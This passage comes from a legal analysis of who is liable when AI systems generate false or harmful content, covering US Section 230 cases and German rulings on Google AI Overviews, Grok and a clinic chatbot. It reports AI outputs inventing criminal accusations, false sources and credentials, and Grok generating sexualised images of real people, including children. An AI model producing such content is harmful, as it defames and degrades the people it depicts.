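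Seeborg drew on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), from the same district. Scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman in advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments, and he alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished advertisements looked like. The judge found a factual dispute about how much Meta had contributed and let the case continue. Seeborg read *Forrest* as accepting that optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract clicks was enough. That reading goes further than *Bouck* required, and it is hard to reconcile with *Kimzey*, since a better layout can make a false claim more effective but doesn't contribute to its falsity.

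In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal court held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. Crowell notes that the judge found no authority for the view that using AI forfeits the defence. The distinction seems sensible, because a model used to decide whether to take down the review of Moran does what human moderators do and adds nothing for customers to read.

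These judges had no evidence before them and decided only whether each complaint could survive if its allegations were true. Because the company has to establish the defence, a plaintiff can usually get past this stage by alleging facts that might defeat it. Seeborg found only that the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta wrote some of the fraudulent advertisements.

### How Bouck ended

The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta's software wrote the false statements, but that argument exposed their case to another federal law. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars large class actions under state law over false statements made in connection with buying or selling certain securities. Meta argued that the lawsuit fell under the Act if its software had written the statements. The investors answered that the advertisements had only persuaded them to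 join chat groups and never mentioned the Chinese company. Seeborg replied that they had lost money only because they bought the company's shares, and he dismissed the case on 11 June.

The investors can try again under federal securities law, though they probably won't, according to the post on Goldman's blog, because such claims are hard to plead. In July, another judge in the district dismissed two similar lawsuits on the same ground. Moran's claim doesn't involve securities, so it would not be dismissed on that ground. Unless the investors revive their case, it will never reveal what Advantage+ Creative wrote for the scammers.

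### The wider argument over generated output

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, think that it does not cover what a chatbot writes. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes Cox, a former congressman, as saying in 2023 that the statute would be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. Wyden, now a senator, has taken the same position. A court interprets the words that Congress passed, and what two legislators say decades later is weak evidence of what those words mean, though their opinions carry some weight with the public.

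During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Section 230 mentions software that can pick, choose, analyse or digest content. He suggested that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond this, and so falls outside the protection. The remark isn't binding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. His examples were also easy ones, because a new poem doesn't digest any particular content. A model that writes "one reviewer alleges fraud" is a harder case, since it is arguably digesting a review.

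Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 against treating a chatbot as the other "information content provider" and the company as merely the host of what the chatbot says. He said that protecting companies from liability for libellous output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", since a program cannot be sued. The definition of "information content provider" also requires a "person or entity", and a chatbot is hard to describe as either.

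Jess Miers, a law professor whom Brown interviewed, has a different reason for rejecting the idea that a chatbot is an independent speaker. Miers describes chatbots as tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial choices, which would make the developers at least partial creators of the output. This argument seems more convincing for a chatbot's general manner, such as how readily it discusses crimes, than for its particular false claims, which developers rarely intend and usually cannot foresee.

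The argument for protecting providers under Section 230 is that a model responds to somebody's prompt using phrases it learned from text that other people wrote. On this view, the provider operates a tool that recombines third-party information, much as a search engine does when it assembles a page of previews. Shaheen finds that existing case law supports reading the statute this way for generative AI, but that the result would be harmful.

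The argument is too broad as a defence of all generated text, because it would also apply to human writers. They too learned their phrases by reading, and nobody thinks that this makes their accusations someone else's information. In *Marshall's Locksmith*, Judge Garland declined to hold that Section 230 protects everything derived from what others supplied. The argument is much stronger for an echo, because the provider can point to one identifiable person who made the false claim about Moran in a post or prompt that the court can read.

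Volokh's objection also has less force when the model repeats a review accurately. Even if Section 230 protects the provider, Moran can still sue the reviewer, though the reviewer may be anonymous or penniless. But if the model makes up a prison sentence and Section 230 protects the provider, Moran has nobody to sue over that claim. Cox and Wyden, like the defenders of immunity they disagree with, tend to treat generated output as a single category, but a model's restatement of a review can contain both repeated and invented claims.

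### Protecting the copied claim but not the added one

Suppose a home-repairs website shows customers this version of (e): "Moran has a fraud conviction. Moran spent two years in prison." The reviewer wrote about the conviction, but no one wrote about prison. Section 230 protects a provider for "any information provided by another". A court could apply that phrase to each sentence separately and protect the provider for the first but not the second.

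This fits what courts already do with websites. Kozinski treated Roommates.com's menus differently from its comment box, and Richie's own remarks on TheDirty.com would have fallen outside the protection that covered his users' posts. This approach would also keep a small addition from exposing the provider to liability for everything the user had said.

Comparing the texts sentence by sentence would work poorly, though, because a model can easily combine the two claims in one sentence, such as "Moran spent two years in prison for fraud". A court would do better to list the factual claims in the output and look for each one in the user's text. It would also have to check whether the output makes each claim in the same way. Looking only for additions would miss the problem in (d), where the software removed "one reviewer alleges" and added nothing.

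The user's instructions matter too. If the user had told the software to mention a prison term, the invention would also be the user's. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding companies liable when they have taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. Neither the user in (e) nor the customers who read the summary deliberately got around any precautions.

Dividing the damages between the copied claim and the invented detail would be harder than separating the words. Suppose a homeowner turns Moran away because of the fraud conviction and would have done so without the invented prison sentence. The provider would argue that its addition therefore did little harm. Moran would answer that a precise detail makes the whole summary look researched, so customers who might have dismissed a rumour about a conviction now believe it. That seems right, and it is probably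 better to let a jury consider this effect when assessing the harm caused by the invented detail than to remove protection from the copied claim altogether.

The comparison requires the original text, which the provider usually holds. Crowell advises companies to label AI-generated text and keep records so they can show that an output came from what users wrote. Since the company has to prove the defence, it should not get that protection if it cannot produce the original review.

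Naming a source in the output does not establish that the source provided the information. James Keene's complaint against Google, as Bot Mutiny reports it, quotes an answer saying that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", but alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If that is true, Wikipedia's editors did not provide the information, and Google's software added both the statement and its attribution to Wikipedia.

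*Wolf River Electric v. Google* raises the same issue. An AI Overview said that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River, a solar company in the state, over its sales practices. The company says there was no such lawsuit and that it lost contracts because of the summary. The sources displayed beside the summary could help Google only if they made the false claim themselves. If they described a lawsuit against other solar businesses and the software attached it to Wolf River, then the software added the damaging part. The company sued in Minnesota state court in 2025, but the early dispute was about whether the case belonged there or in federal court, which doesn't help answer the Section 230 question.

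### Photographs edited by Grok

Around the end of 2025, people began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promoted the trend at one point. As with a paraphrase, the user supplies the original and the software returns a changed version.

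Women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations have brought a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California. xAI wanted them to reveal their names, but the judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them use pseudonyms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The judge later refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, apparently in late September 2026, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive images to train it further. In November, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported claims by several people that Grok had made naked images from photographs taken of them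 as children.

The judge's rulings on names and venue do not address Section 230. In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user over such images while it was itself a defendant, which gives some indication of whom it holds responsible. It is also challenging a Minnesota law that bans AI-generated nude images of real people, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that the company waited until the last minute to sue and has not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. A federal judge refused to block the law on 31 July, the day before it took effect, and again on 4 September, according to the office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). An appeals court then seems to have sided with xAI, since CBS News' *Federal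 appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the law is on hold.

If xAI relies on Section 230, its best argument is that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea of undressing the person in it, while Grok is a neutral tool that edits whatever people upload. But the photograph was usually harmless, and the instruction alone would have hurt hardly anyone. The victims are suing over a picture of a naked body, which the model generated. That is a stronger case of material contribution than *Bouck*, where the scammers' message was fraudulent before Meta's software improved it. The case would be different if a user uploaded a fake nude made elsewhere and asked Grok only to brighten it.

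The picture's harm depends on both the face from the photograph, which makes the victim recognisable, and the body added by the model, which makes the picture degrading. A court therefore could not separate the copied part from the added part and would have to judge the picture as a whole, as Kozinski did with the message with the "not" removed.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so prosecutors could bring charges over sexual images of children even if a court decided that users had provided them. That exception does not help the women, whose case is civil. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so if generated images counted as information from users, xAI could try to use it against Minnesota's law too.

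### No right to an early appeal

A provider that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 may have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided on 10 August 2026, arose from thousands of lawsuits over the design of social media, many of them alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. The trial judge refused to dismiss some of the claims under Section 230, and Meta appealed at once. The case did not involve generated text.

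In US federal courts, a party normally cannot appeal until the case ends. A narrow exception covers rulings that an appeal after trial could not put right. EFF, the digital rights group, explains that the exception depends on whether a company has immunity from liability or the stronger immunity from suit. A company with immunity from liability can go to trial, lose, and have an appeals court reverse the judgment. Immunity from suit is a right not to face trial at all, which a later appeal cannot restore.

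Meta argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from suit. It relied on a provision that rules out both a "cause of action" and "liability" under inconsistent state laws, and said that if the ban on causes of action only prevented liability, the separate ban on liability would be redundant. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that the provision only overrides state laws. Congress might have mentioned causes of action to cover injunctions as well as damages, or might have repeated itself to be safe. In other statutes, such as one protecting charities from antitrust claims over gift annuities, Congress had granted immunity from suit explicitly. The Ninth Circuit therefore held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, as the Tenth Circuit had in 2016.

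Nguyen conceded that earlier opinions had sometimes called the protection "immunity from suit", but said none had decided the point. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) accuses the court of dismissing its own past language as sloppy. The article's practical complaint is fair, because a company that wins its appeal after a trial has already paid its lawyers, a cost that Kozinski thought the statute should spare it. Companies can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but when Meta asked at an earlier stage, the judge refused.

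This makes *Bouck* more important to AI providers in California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit than its quiet end in June suggests. A plaintiff who plausibly alleges that a model added something unlawful can now expect to see the company's prompts, outputs and internal records before any appeals court considers the defence. State courts have their own rules about appeals, so the holding does not govern a case like *Starbuck*.

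Producing this evidence burdens providers, but without it a judge often cannot decide who supplied a claim. Moran will typically have seen only the summary. The provider has the review and the logs, and until it produces them, neither Moran nor the judge can tell whether the claim about prison came from a customer or from the model.

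## Adoption: when German courts treat generated text as the provider's own

Germany has no equivalent of Section 230. If a German website shows customers a false accusation against Lee Moran, a court asks how far the company that runs the site has made the accusation its own. German judges developed this approach for websites and search engines, and since 2025 they have had to apply it to model-generated text.

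### Direct and indirect liability

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets Moran ask a court to order someone to stop interfering with Moran's rights, including the right to a good reputation. Moran could get this order without showing that anyone was at fault.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, distinguishes two kinds of defendant. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes, despite having the legal power to prevent it. For a website, the main practical difference is timing, because an indirect interferer is liable only if it neglects a duty to check the content, and that duty usually begins when somebody complains.

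A company that displays other people's content is normally an indirect interferer, but it becomes a direct one if it adopts the content (*Zu-eigen-Machen*, "making one's own"). A company adopts content if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that it has visibly taken responsibility for it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about finding adoption. US law differs. In the case of TheDirty.com, the Sixth Circuit refused to hold the website's operator liable for "adopting" his users' posts.

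Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act separately protects hosts, which are services that store information at a user's request. A host is not liable for that information if it does not know the information is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. This is close to the distributor standard that *Zeran* removed from American internet law. Article 6 also lets national courts order a host to end or prevent a violation, so the protection helps a host more against damages than against the kind of order Moran would want first.

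A home-repairs website that stores a customer's review of Moran is plainly a host of that review. It is less clearly a host of a summary its software writes, because the customer did not write the summary or ask the website to store it.

### Autocomplete and search results

The cases about generated text started from two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. The first, from 2013, concerned Google's autocomplete function, which suggests words to add to a search. It draws on what earlier users typed, so it repeats users' words in a simple way. The court held that Google was responsible in principle for the suggestions as its own, because its program processed the queries and formed the word combinations rather than passively passing them on. But Google's wrong was failing to prevent harmful combinations, and the court required only steps that were possible and reasonable. Google did not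 normally have to act until it learned of a possible violation.

The 2018 ruling was about ordinary search results. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a general duty to check every page would threaten their existence. A search engine operator also has no relationship with the people who write the pages it finds, so it cannot easily investigate a dispute. It has to act only once it receives a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance.

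In 2013, the court treated the suggestions as Google's own but held that Google became liable only after it was warned about them. A court can therefore attribute generated text to a provider without making the provider liable from the moment the text appears.

### "Yes, Verlagshaus24 is known for..."

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines. The publishing house sells its publications through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the shop's name.

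The AI Overview on 20 January began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. Six days later, another began by confirming that there were "indications" of scams. Both then listed the typical features of the scam and advised readers what to do. The overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overviews had changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

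On 28 May the court granted an interim injunction, which carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information in response to a search and had not adopted it. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* identifies three arguments in the court's response.

The first reason was that the overview used its own words and structure. None of the linked pages had the same sequence of summary, list of features and advice, and the opening "Yes" did more than present links. The court added that Google was responsible for what the algorithms produced because only Google could influence them.

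The court's second argument, which it introduced with "above all", was that the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. Google's software had connected the publishers with the dubious business, though none of the linked pages did.

The third reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy. They could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, a false claim that took some investigation to disprove could stay online with nobody answerable for it. Volokh makes a similar objection to giving chatbot companies immunity in the United States. This argument supports making Google liable, but it does little to establish whose words they were.

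Google's reliance on the two earlier rulings failed for related reasons. The 2018 ruling protected search engines because people need them to use the internet, but users could navigate the web with links alone before AI Overviews existed. Google could also check an overview against its source pages without contacting the people who wrote them. The other ruling didn't apply because it concerned autocomplete, which only completes a user's question, whereas the overview gave an answer.

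### Links, warnings and notice

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could discover that it is false. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Because some people read only the front page, a headline that makes sense on its own must be lawful on its own. The overview was also a complete statement, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges also saw a tension in Google's position, because a summary would be of little use if users had to check it against every link.

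The court in *Walters v. OpenAI* was more receptive to this kind of argument, partly because ChatGPT had shown Riehl a message that it could not open the document, while the Munich overview displayed sources that seemed to support its claims. But the Munich court's reasoning would also make it hard for a provider to rely on a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

The court thought it might be right to require Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Reports of the judgment can nevertheless give the impression that Google is now liable for every overview from the moment it appears. The court did reject the limit to obvious violations. If other courts follow this reasoning, a German provider might still get a warning first, but it would then have to compare the output with its sources instead of waiting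 for proof that the violation was obvious.

The case continued after the overviews changed because Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop making the claims. Google also could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again, whereas a newspaper that has corrected an online article can predict what will appear on the page the next day.

### What depended on invention and what on rewording

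The parent company asked the court to ban ten claims and won on eight. Its subsidiary won on seven of nine. The claims differed in how closely they followed anything a human had written.

| Claim | What other people's pages contained | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers have ties to certain dubious companies | Nothing that connected them | Banned it as false |
| They run scams or are known for doing so | Negative customer reviews, but nothing reliable about subscription traps or the supposed ties | Banned it as an opinion with a false basis |
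| They trick customers into subscriptions | Complaints about service, but none about being tricked into subscribing | Banned it as an opinion without a factual basis |
| The shop bills people after phone calls that never took place | A law firm's article about another business | Banned it as false |
| They demand money from customers who have paid, fail to unlock digital content and ignore inquiries | Possibly some customer reviews | Banned it because Google had not shown that it was true |
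| They work with a particular debt collector | Complaints about debt collection | Refused, because the publishers had not disproved it |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Not relevant, since neither overview contained the claim | Refused, because readers would have to infer it |

The two refusals show some limits. Working with a debt collector is not shameful enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers did not mention it in their sworn statement. The last claim was at most an opinion readers might form themselves, and the court would not require Google to anticipate every conclusion they could draw.

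The row about payments, digital content and inquiries matters most for echoes. Google had pointed to negative reviews of the publishers on several websites, including complaints about paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court replied that a few reviews by unknown users do not prove their claims. Google had not shown that it or its software had checked the reviews. Under German law, the speaker must prove that a damaging factual claim is true, whereas in the United States Moran would have to prove that it was false.

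Google also could not say that it had only linked to the reviews. LG München I held that Google had adopted the reviewers' claims at least to the extent that it had used them to formulate statements the reviews did not contain "in that form and word for word". Read literally, this means that rewording a claim is enough to adopt it. Even if a model paraphrased a review perfectly, its provider would have adopted the claim, because the reviewer had not written that sentence.

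The judgment can also be read more narrowly. "The company ignores written inquiries" describes a general practice, so it could be false even if a reviewer truthfully complained that nobody answered two emails. The judgment does not reproduce the reviews, so it is hard to tell how much the software generalised from them. The claim that the publishers often change their names is also hard to classify. Google cited forum posts about name changes, but the court found that none of the linked pages described the particular switching that the overview alleged.

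The argument about invention does not apply to an accurate paraphrase, and the argument about a missing remedy hardly applies, because the victim can sue the person who wrote the original. The remaining support is the argument about Google's own words and one sentence about reviews in a judgment that mostly concerned a made-up connection. These do support treating a faithful paraphrase as the provider's own, but they are a weak basis for a general rule.

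### The perfume case in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same Google feature. The claimant belonged to a perfume group and could enforce the trademarks for several well-known scents. Users had asked Google for "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate expensive ones. AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation, named imitations of each perfume and linked to their sellers. Google sometimes showed advertisements for imitations above the overview.

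The claimant wanted the court to ban these mentions whatever their source. Under EU law, a defendant infringes a trademark only if it actively uses the trademark, has some control over that use, and uses it in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice had already held that Google does not itself use a trademark when it lets advertisers buy it as a search keyword. The Berlin court applied the same reasoning to AI answers and rejected the application. A claim under unfair competition law also failed, because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors.

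Trademark law can explain this result without contradicting the Munich decision. If a newspaper publishes its own article comparing expensive perfumes with cheap imitations, it is responsible for any libel in the article, but nobody would think it was using the trademarks to sell perfume. The Berlin court could have decided the case on that ground alone.

The court also found, in the language of the adoption test, that Google did not present the answers as its own content, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them. In its view, a normally informed and reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content. The court thought no disclaimer was necessary, even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. It found that Google did not control the content of the answers, which depended on what third parties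 had published.

Trademark law does not explain those findings. The Munich judges thought that users would read an overview as a finished statement, and that only Google could influence the algorithms. Both courts were describing how an ordinary person understands the same product, and neither cited a survey. Google decides how its software summarises, while other people decide what there is to summarise, so the findings about control contradict each other less than they seem to. The two courts differed on the legal question of which kind of control matters.

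The facts differed as well. The perfume group did not complain that the software had invented an imitation or misrepresented a seller, so it could not use the strongest argument from the Munich case. It also told the court that its case was not about Google failing to act after a complaint. The two decisions are therefore compatible on invented claims, but they suggest different outcomes for summaries that follow their sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents them as two sides of an emerging debate. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, finds in both the principle that a provider largely loses the protection of an intermediary once users understand the output as the provider's own statement. That is probably right, but it does not settle when users understand output that way.

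### Grok's account in Hamburg

In an earlier case, the court had found adoption more quickly. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. One association on the list denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an injunction. LG Hamburg (2025) granted it on 23 September without a hearing. xAI submitted nothing when given the chance to respond, so it had not met its burden of showing that the claim was true.

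The court addressed responsibility in two sentences, holding that the company that operates the account is responsible for AI-generated statements on it and had "at any rate" adopted them by presenting them there. The judges also rejected the idea that users discount Grok's posts because it is software. Grok had described its statements as based on facts, which the judges thought would give it extra credibility.

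The court seems to use the phrase "at any rate" to avoid a problem. A company can adopt only what someone else has said, and the order does not identify anyone else who said this. If the software made the claim up, xAI was the first to publish it and there was nothing to adopt. If the software took the claim from a post or an article, the order goes beyond Munich, because it relies on where the statement appeared rather than on any change of wording. An account that posts under its own name looks more like a speaker than a box above a list of links, but the reasoning is very brief and no one argued the other side.

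### Liability without adoption: Frankfurt and Hamm

Two other courts considered false AI answers without asking whether a company had adopted somebody else's words. In Frankfurt, a group of doctors objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. Heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they relied on competition law, which limits how a dominant company may obstruct other businesses. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the court dismissed their application on 10 September 2025 because it found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. The judges thought a false overview might be an unlawful obstruction. That would help a business that depends on Google for customers, but Moran could hardly use it against a small home-repairs website.

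The Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic on 12 May 2026. A visitor had asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether the two doctors who ran it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot wrongly answered that they were. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, which forbids businesses from making misleading statements about their qualifications.

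The clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that another company had built it, and that the material supplied to it contained no such claim. The court rejected these arguments and treated the chatbot as a technical means the clinic used to communicate with patients. After the association complained, the clinic had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", which the court took as proof that the clinic had been in control. Any careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about qualifications, so the clinic should have taken these steps before launch.

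The clinic could not rely on the autocomplete ruling as a defence, because German courts no longer apply indirect interferer liability in unfair competition law. It was liable for its own misleading statement. The Hamm decision is therefore a good precedent for cases where a company's chatbot misdescribes the company's services, but a weaker one for cases where a chatbot repeats what a customer said about somebody else.

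### Where the appeals stand

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are converging, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to revisit the question in the Hamm case. The list omits Berlin, and the Frankfurt court dismissed the claim it heard. The four courts agree that a company does not escape responsibility merely because software wrote the text, but they have no common test for text based on someone else's.

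Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment, which was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported it in June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The publishers, like the claimants in Berlin, Hamburg and Frankfurt, had asked only for an interim injunction. Under German procedure, such cases can go no further than a higher regional court, so these disputes can reach the Federal Court of Justice only if someone brings a full lawsuit.

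The Hamm case was a full lawsuit, and the court gave permission to appeal. But it concerns a business's statements about itself, under a branch of law that does not distinguish between direct and indirect interferers, so the Federal Court of Justice could decide it without addressing adoption. For now, a provider that summarises reviews in Germany has to work with regional courts that disagree.

### Moran's case in a German court

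In variant (c), customers of the home-repairs website read that "one reviewer alleges fraud". The provider's best argument is that an average customer can see from this attribution that the accusation comes from a reviewer. The Federal Court of Justice has also urged caution before finding adoption. The Berlin court's view of users supports the provider too, because people who visit a review site expect its summaries to report reviews. However, the software chose the words, and under the literal reading of the Munich decision that would be enough for adoption. The provider has probably not adopted the accusation, because the rewording in Munich also presented the claims as fact, which this summary does not do.

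The provider would then be an indirect interferer, and Moran would have to complain first. The complaint should have more effect than one against a search engine. The 2018 ruling limited search engines' duties partly because they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they find, but a review site can usually ask its reviewer for evidence of the conviction. If the reviewer offers none, keeping the accusation in the summary would be difficult to justify.

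In (d), the summary reads "Moran has a fraud conviction". It no longer attributes the claim to anyone, and a customer who reads nothing else will assume the website has established it as fact. A court that followed Munich would very likely find adoption, even with a link to the review beside the sentence. The provider would then have to prove the conviction, and one anonymous review would not be enough. A court that followed Berlin might still see a summary of other people's content. But Berlin reasoned that users do not expect a search engine to create content. That reasoning is less persuasive when a company has designed a page about local tradespeople and put its own description of each one at the top.

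Omitting the attribution "one reviewer alleges" has a clearer effect under German law than under American law. Under section 578 of the Restatement, the provider republishes the accusation with or without those words, and it is uncertain whether omitting them changes anything under Section 230. Under the German adoption test, omitting them may make the provider liable from the start rather than only after a complaint.

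Variant (f), in which a stranger asks "Is Moran a fraudster?" and the system answers "Yes", is closest to the Munich facts. The Munich court began its analysis with the overview's opening "Yes". The stranger supplied the word "fraudster", but only in a question, so the system alone made an assertion. Google's position in Munich was slightly worse because its own autocomplete had offered the word "scam". That difference seems minor, since the court based liability on the answer, not the suggestion.

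The provider could argue that the stranger provoked the answer. The Hamm court left open whether a company is liable for false answers to slanted questions, but it did not consider the patient's question slanted, and "Is Moran a fraudster?" has the same form as that question. In a copyright case, a Munich court held the operator responsible for what its model produced in response to simple prompts. The provider would have a better argument if the stranger had written "Explain how Moran cheated all those customers."

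The provider could also argue that "fraudster" is an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. The publishers faced the same argument over "dubious business practices" and won, because the opinion rested on a connection that did not exist. If the false conviction led the system to output "Yes", Moran should win for the same reason.

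## The user as speaker: prompting, inviting and passing on

A provider can also answer Moran by arguing that the person who typed the prompt is responsible. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records that OpenAI made a similar argument in a German copyright case, claiming that the user steers the creative process and that its software is only an aid. On this view a chatbot is like a word processor, whose maker nobody sues over a libellous letter, so Moran should sue whoever typed the accusation, not the provider.

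### Is a chatbot like a word processor?

The comparison assumes that the user supplied the claim. The user did so for the quotation in (a) and the reworded review in (b), where the user told the system about the conviction. In *Walters*, however, the user supplied a link and ChatGPT made up the embezzlement. A customer who reads a summary of other people's reviews does not supply the claim either. Even when the accusation is the user's, the model determines the wording. It may write "convicted" where the user typed "charged", which a word processor correcting spelling would not do.

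The argument also assumes that the user chose to generate the text. Users do choose to get an answer, but unlike someone typing, they usually can't choose which one. In a later case against the music generator Suno, GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights in Germany, entered an identical prompt up to 176 times for one song. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) accepted that the same prompt did not always produce the same result.

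Finally, the user is said to control who sees the output. This is persuasive for a draft in a private chat, because Moran's customers will not see it unless the user sends it. But users can have less control than it seems. ChatGPT let them share a conversation through a public link, and according to LG München I, search engines could index those links. When a website shows a summary to every visitor, the provider controls the audience.

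All three assumptions more or less hold in (a) and (b). The argument also depends on the user's responsibility excluding the provider's, but the republication rule lets Moran sue both the source of an accusation and whoever repeats it.

The tool argument did succeed in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity. The court concluded that when a shopper sends Perplexity's AI assistant to Amazon's website, it is the shopper who "accesses" Amazon's computers under federal hacking law, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court limited its holding to computer access and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

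### Supplying a claim, eliciting a statement, showing it to others

A user may supply a claim, prompt a statement with a question or instruction, or show the output to other people. In (b), one person does all three, but a different person could do each. For example, a customer might post the accusation in a review, a homeowner might ask a chatbot about Moran, and a neighbour might copy the answer into a local Facebook group. Under the tool argument, each of them is "the user".

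A user who supplies a claim publishes it only if it reaches another person. A review is published as soon as another customer reads it. An accusation typed into a private chat reaches only a computer, so the user has probably not published it unless the provider's staff read the conversation.

The system's reply in (a) arguably counts as a publication, but the accuser learns nothing new about Moran from it. In a state that presumes harm from a false accusation of crime, Moran might in theory win a token sum, but a court would have little reason to award more.

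The answer changes if somebody else uses the same account. Suppose two people at a property management firm share one. The first mentions Moran's fraud conviction to the system, which later tells the second, "you mentioned Moran's fraud conviction". The second person had never heard of it and may stop hiring Moran. The provider has passed the accusation on to a new reader, even though the quotation is accurate and the account is the same.

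The stranger in (f) should not be liable for asking whether Moran is a fraudster. But a person who gets someone else to publish a libel is liable along with the publisher, and it would be strange if using software were an excuse. So a user who tells an AI agent to accuse Moran of an invented crime on a review site is responsible for the accusation, even if the agent chooses the wording.

The ordinary republication rule applies to a user who shows the output to others. Saying that the statement came from a chatbot is no better a defence than saying it came from a customer. The warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* may count against this user, because it looks careless to read that a chatbot makes mistakes and then post its accusation of crime without checking it.

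In the United States, though, Section 230 protects users as well as providers. The neighbour who copies the answer into the Facebook group could argue that the AI company provided the information. That argument becomes stronger the more willing courts are to treat generated text as the company's own creation, as in *Bouck*. It would not help the customer who supplied the accusation, because that customer is at least partly responsible for creating it.

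### When the plaintiff asked for the statement

Under section 583 of the Restatement, people who consent to the publication of a defamatory statement about themselves cannot sue over it, even if the speaker acted out of malice. A user who asks for an accusation against Moran does not consent on Moran's behalf, so the provider cannot use this defence in (a) or (b). The rule matters when people prompt a chatbot about themselves and then sue.

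In *Lee v. Paulsen* (1975), the Supreme Court of Oregon applied this rule to a teacher whose school district had decided not to renew his contract. The district's lawyer had given the reasons in a letter. At a public meeting, the teacher's own lawyer asked the school board to state them, and the teacher then sued over the statement. The court explained that judges do not want people to create the basis for their own lawsuits, although a plaintiff can lose on this ground without intending to set a trap. It cited a Michigan case from 1900 in which a man had privately accused a woman of stealing his wheel. She fetched a police officer and asked him to hear the man's version, so she could not sue over what the man told the officer.

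The Oregon teacher knew what the board would say. The court contrasted this with the case of a ship's captain who asked a former employer for a letter about the captain's services. The letter questioned the captain's "loyalty and integrity", and the captain won because asking for a reference does not amount to asking for a libel. But in *Christensen v. Marvin*, decided on the same day as the teacher's case, the Oregon court ruled against a plaintiff who had not known the wording in advance. It quoted a Restatement comment that having "reason to know" that the statement may be defamatory is enough.

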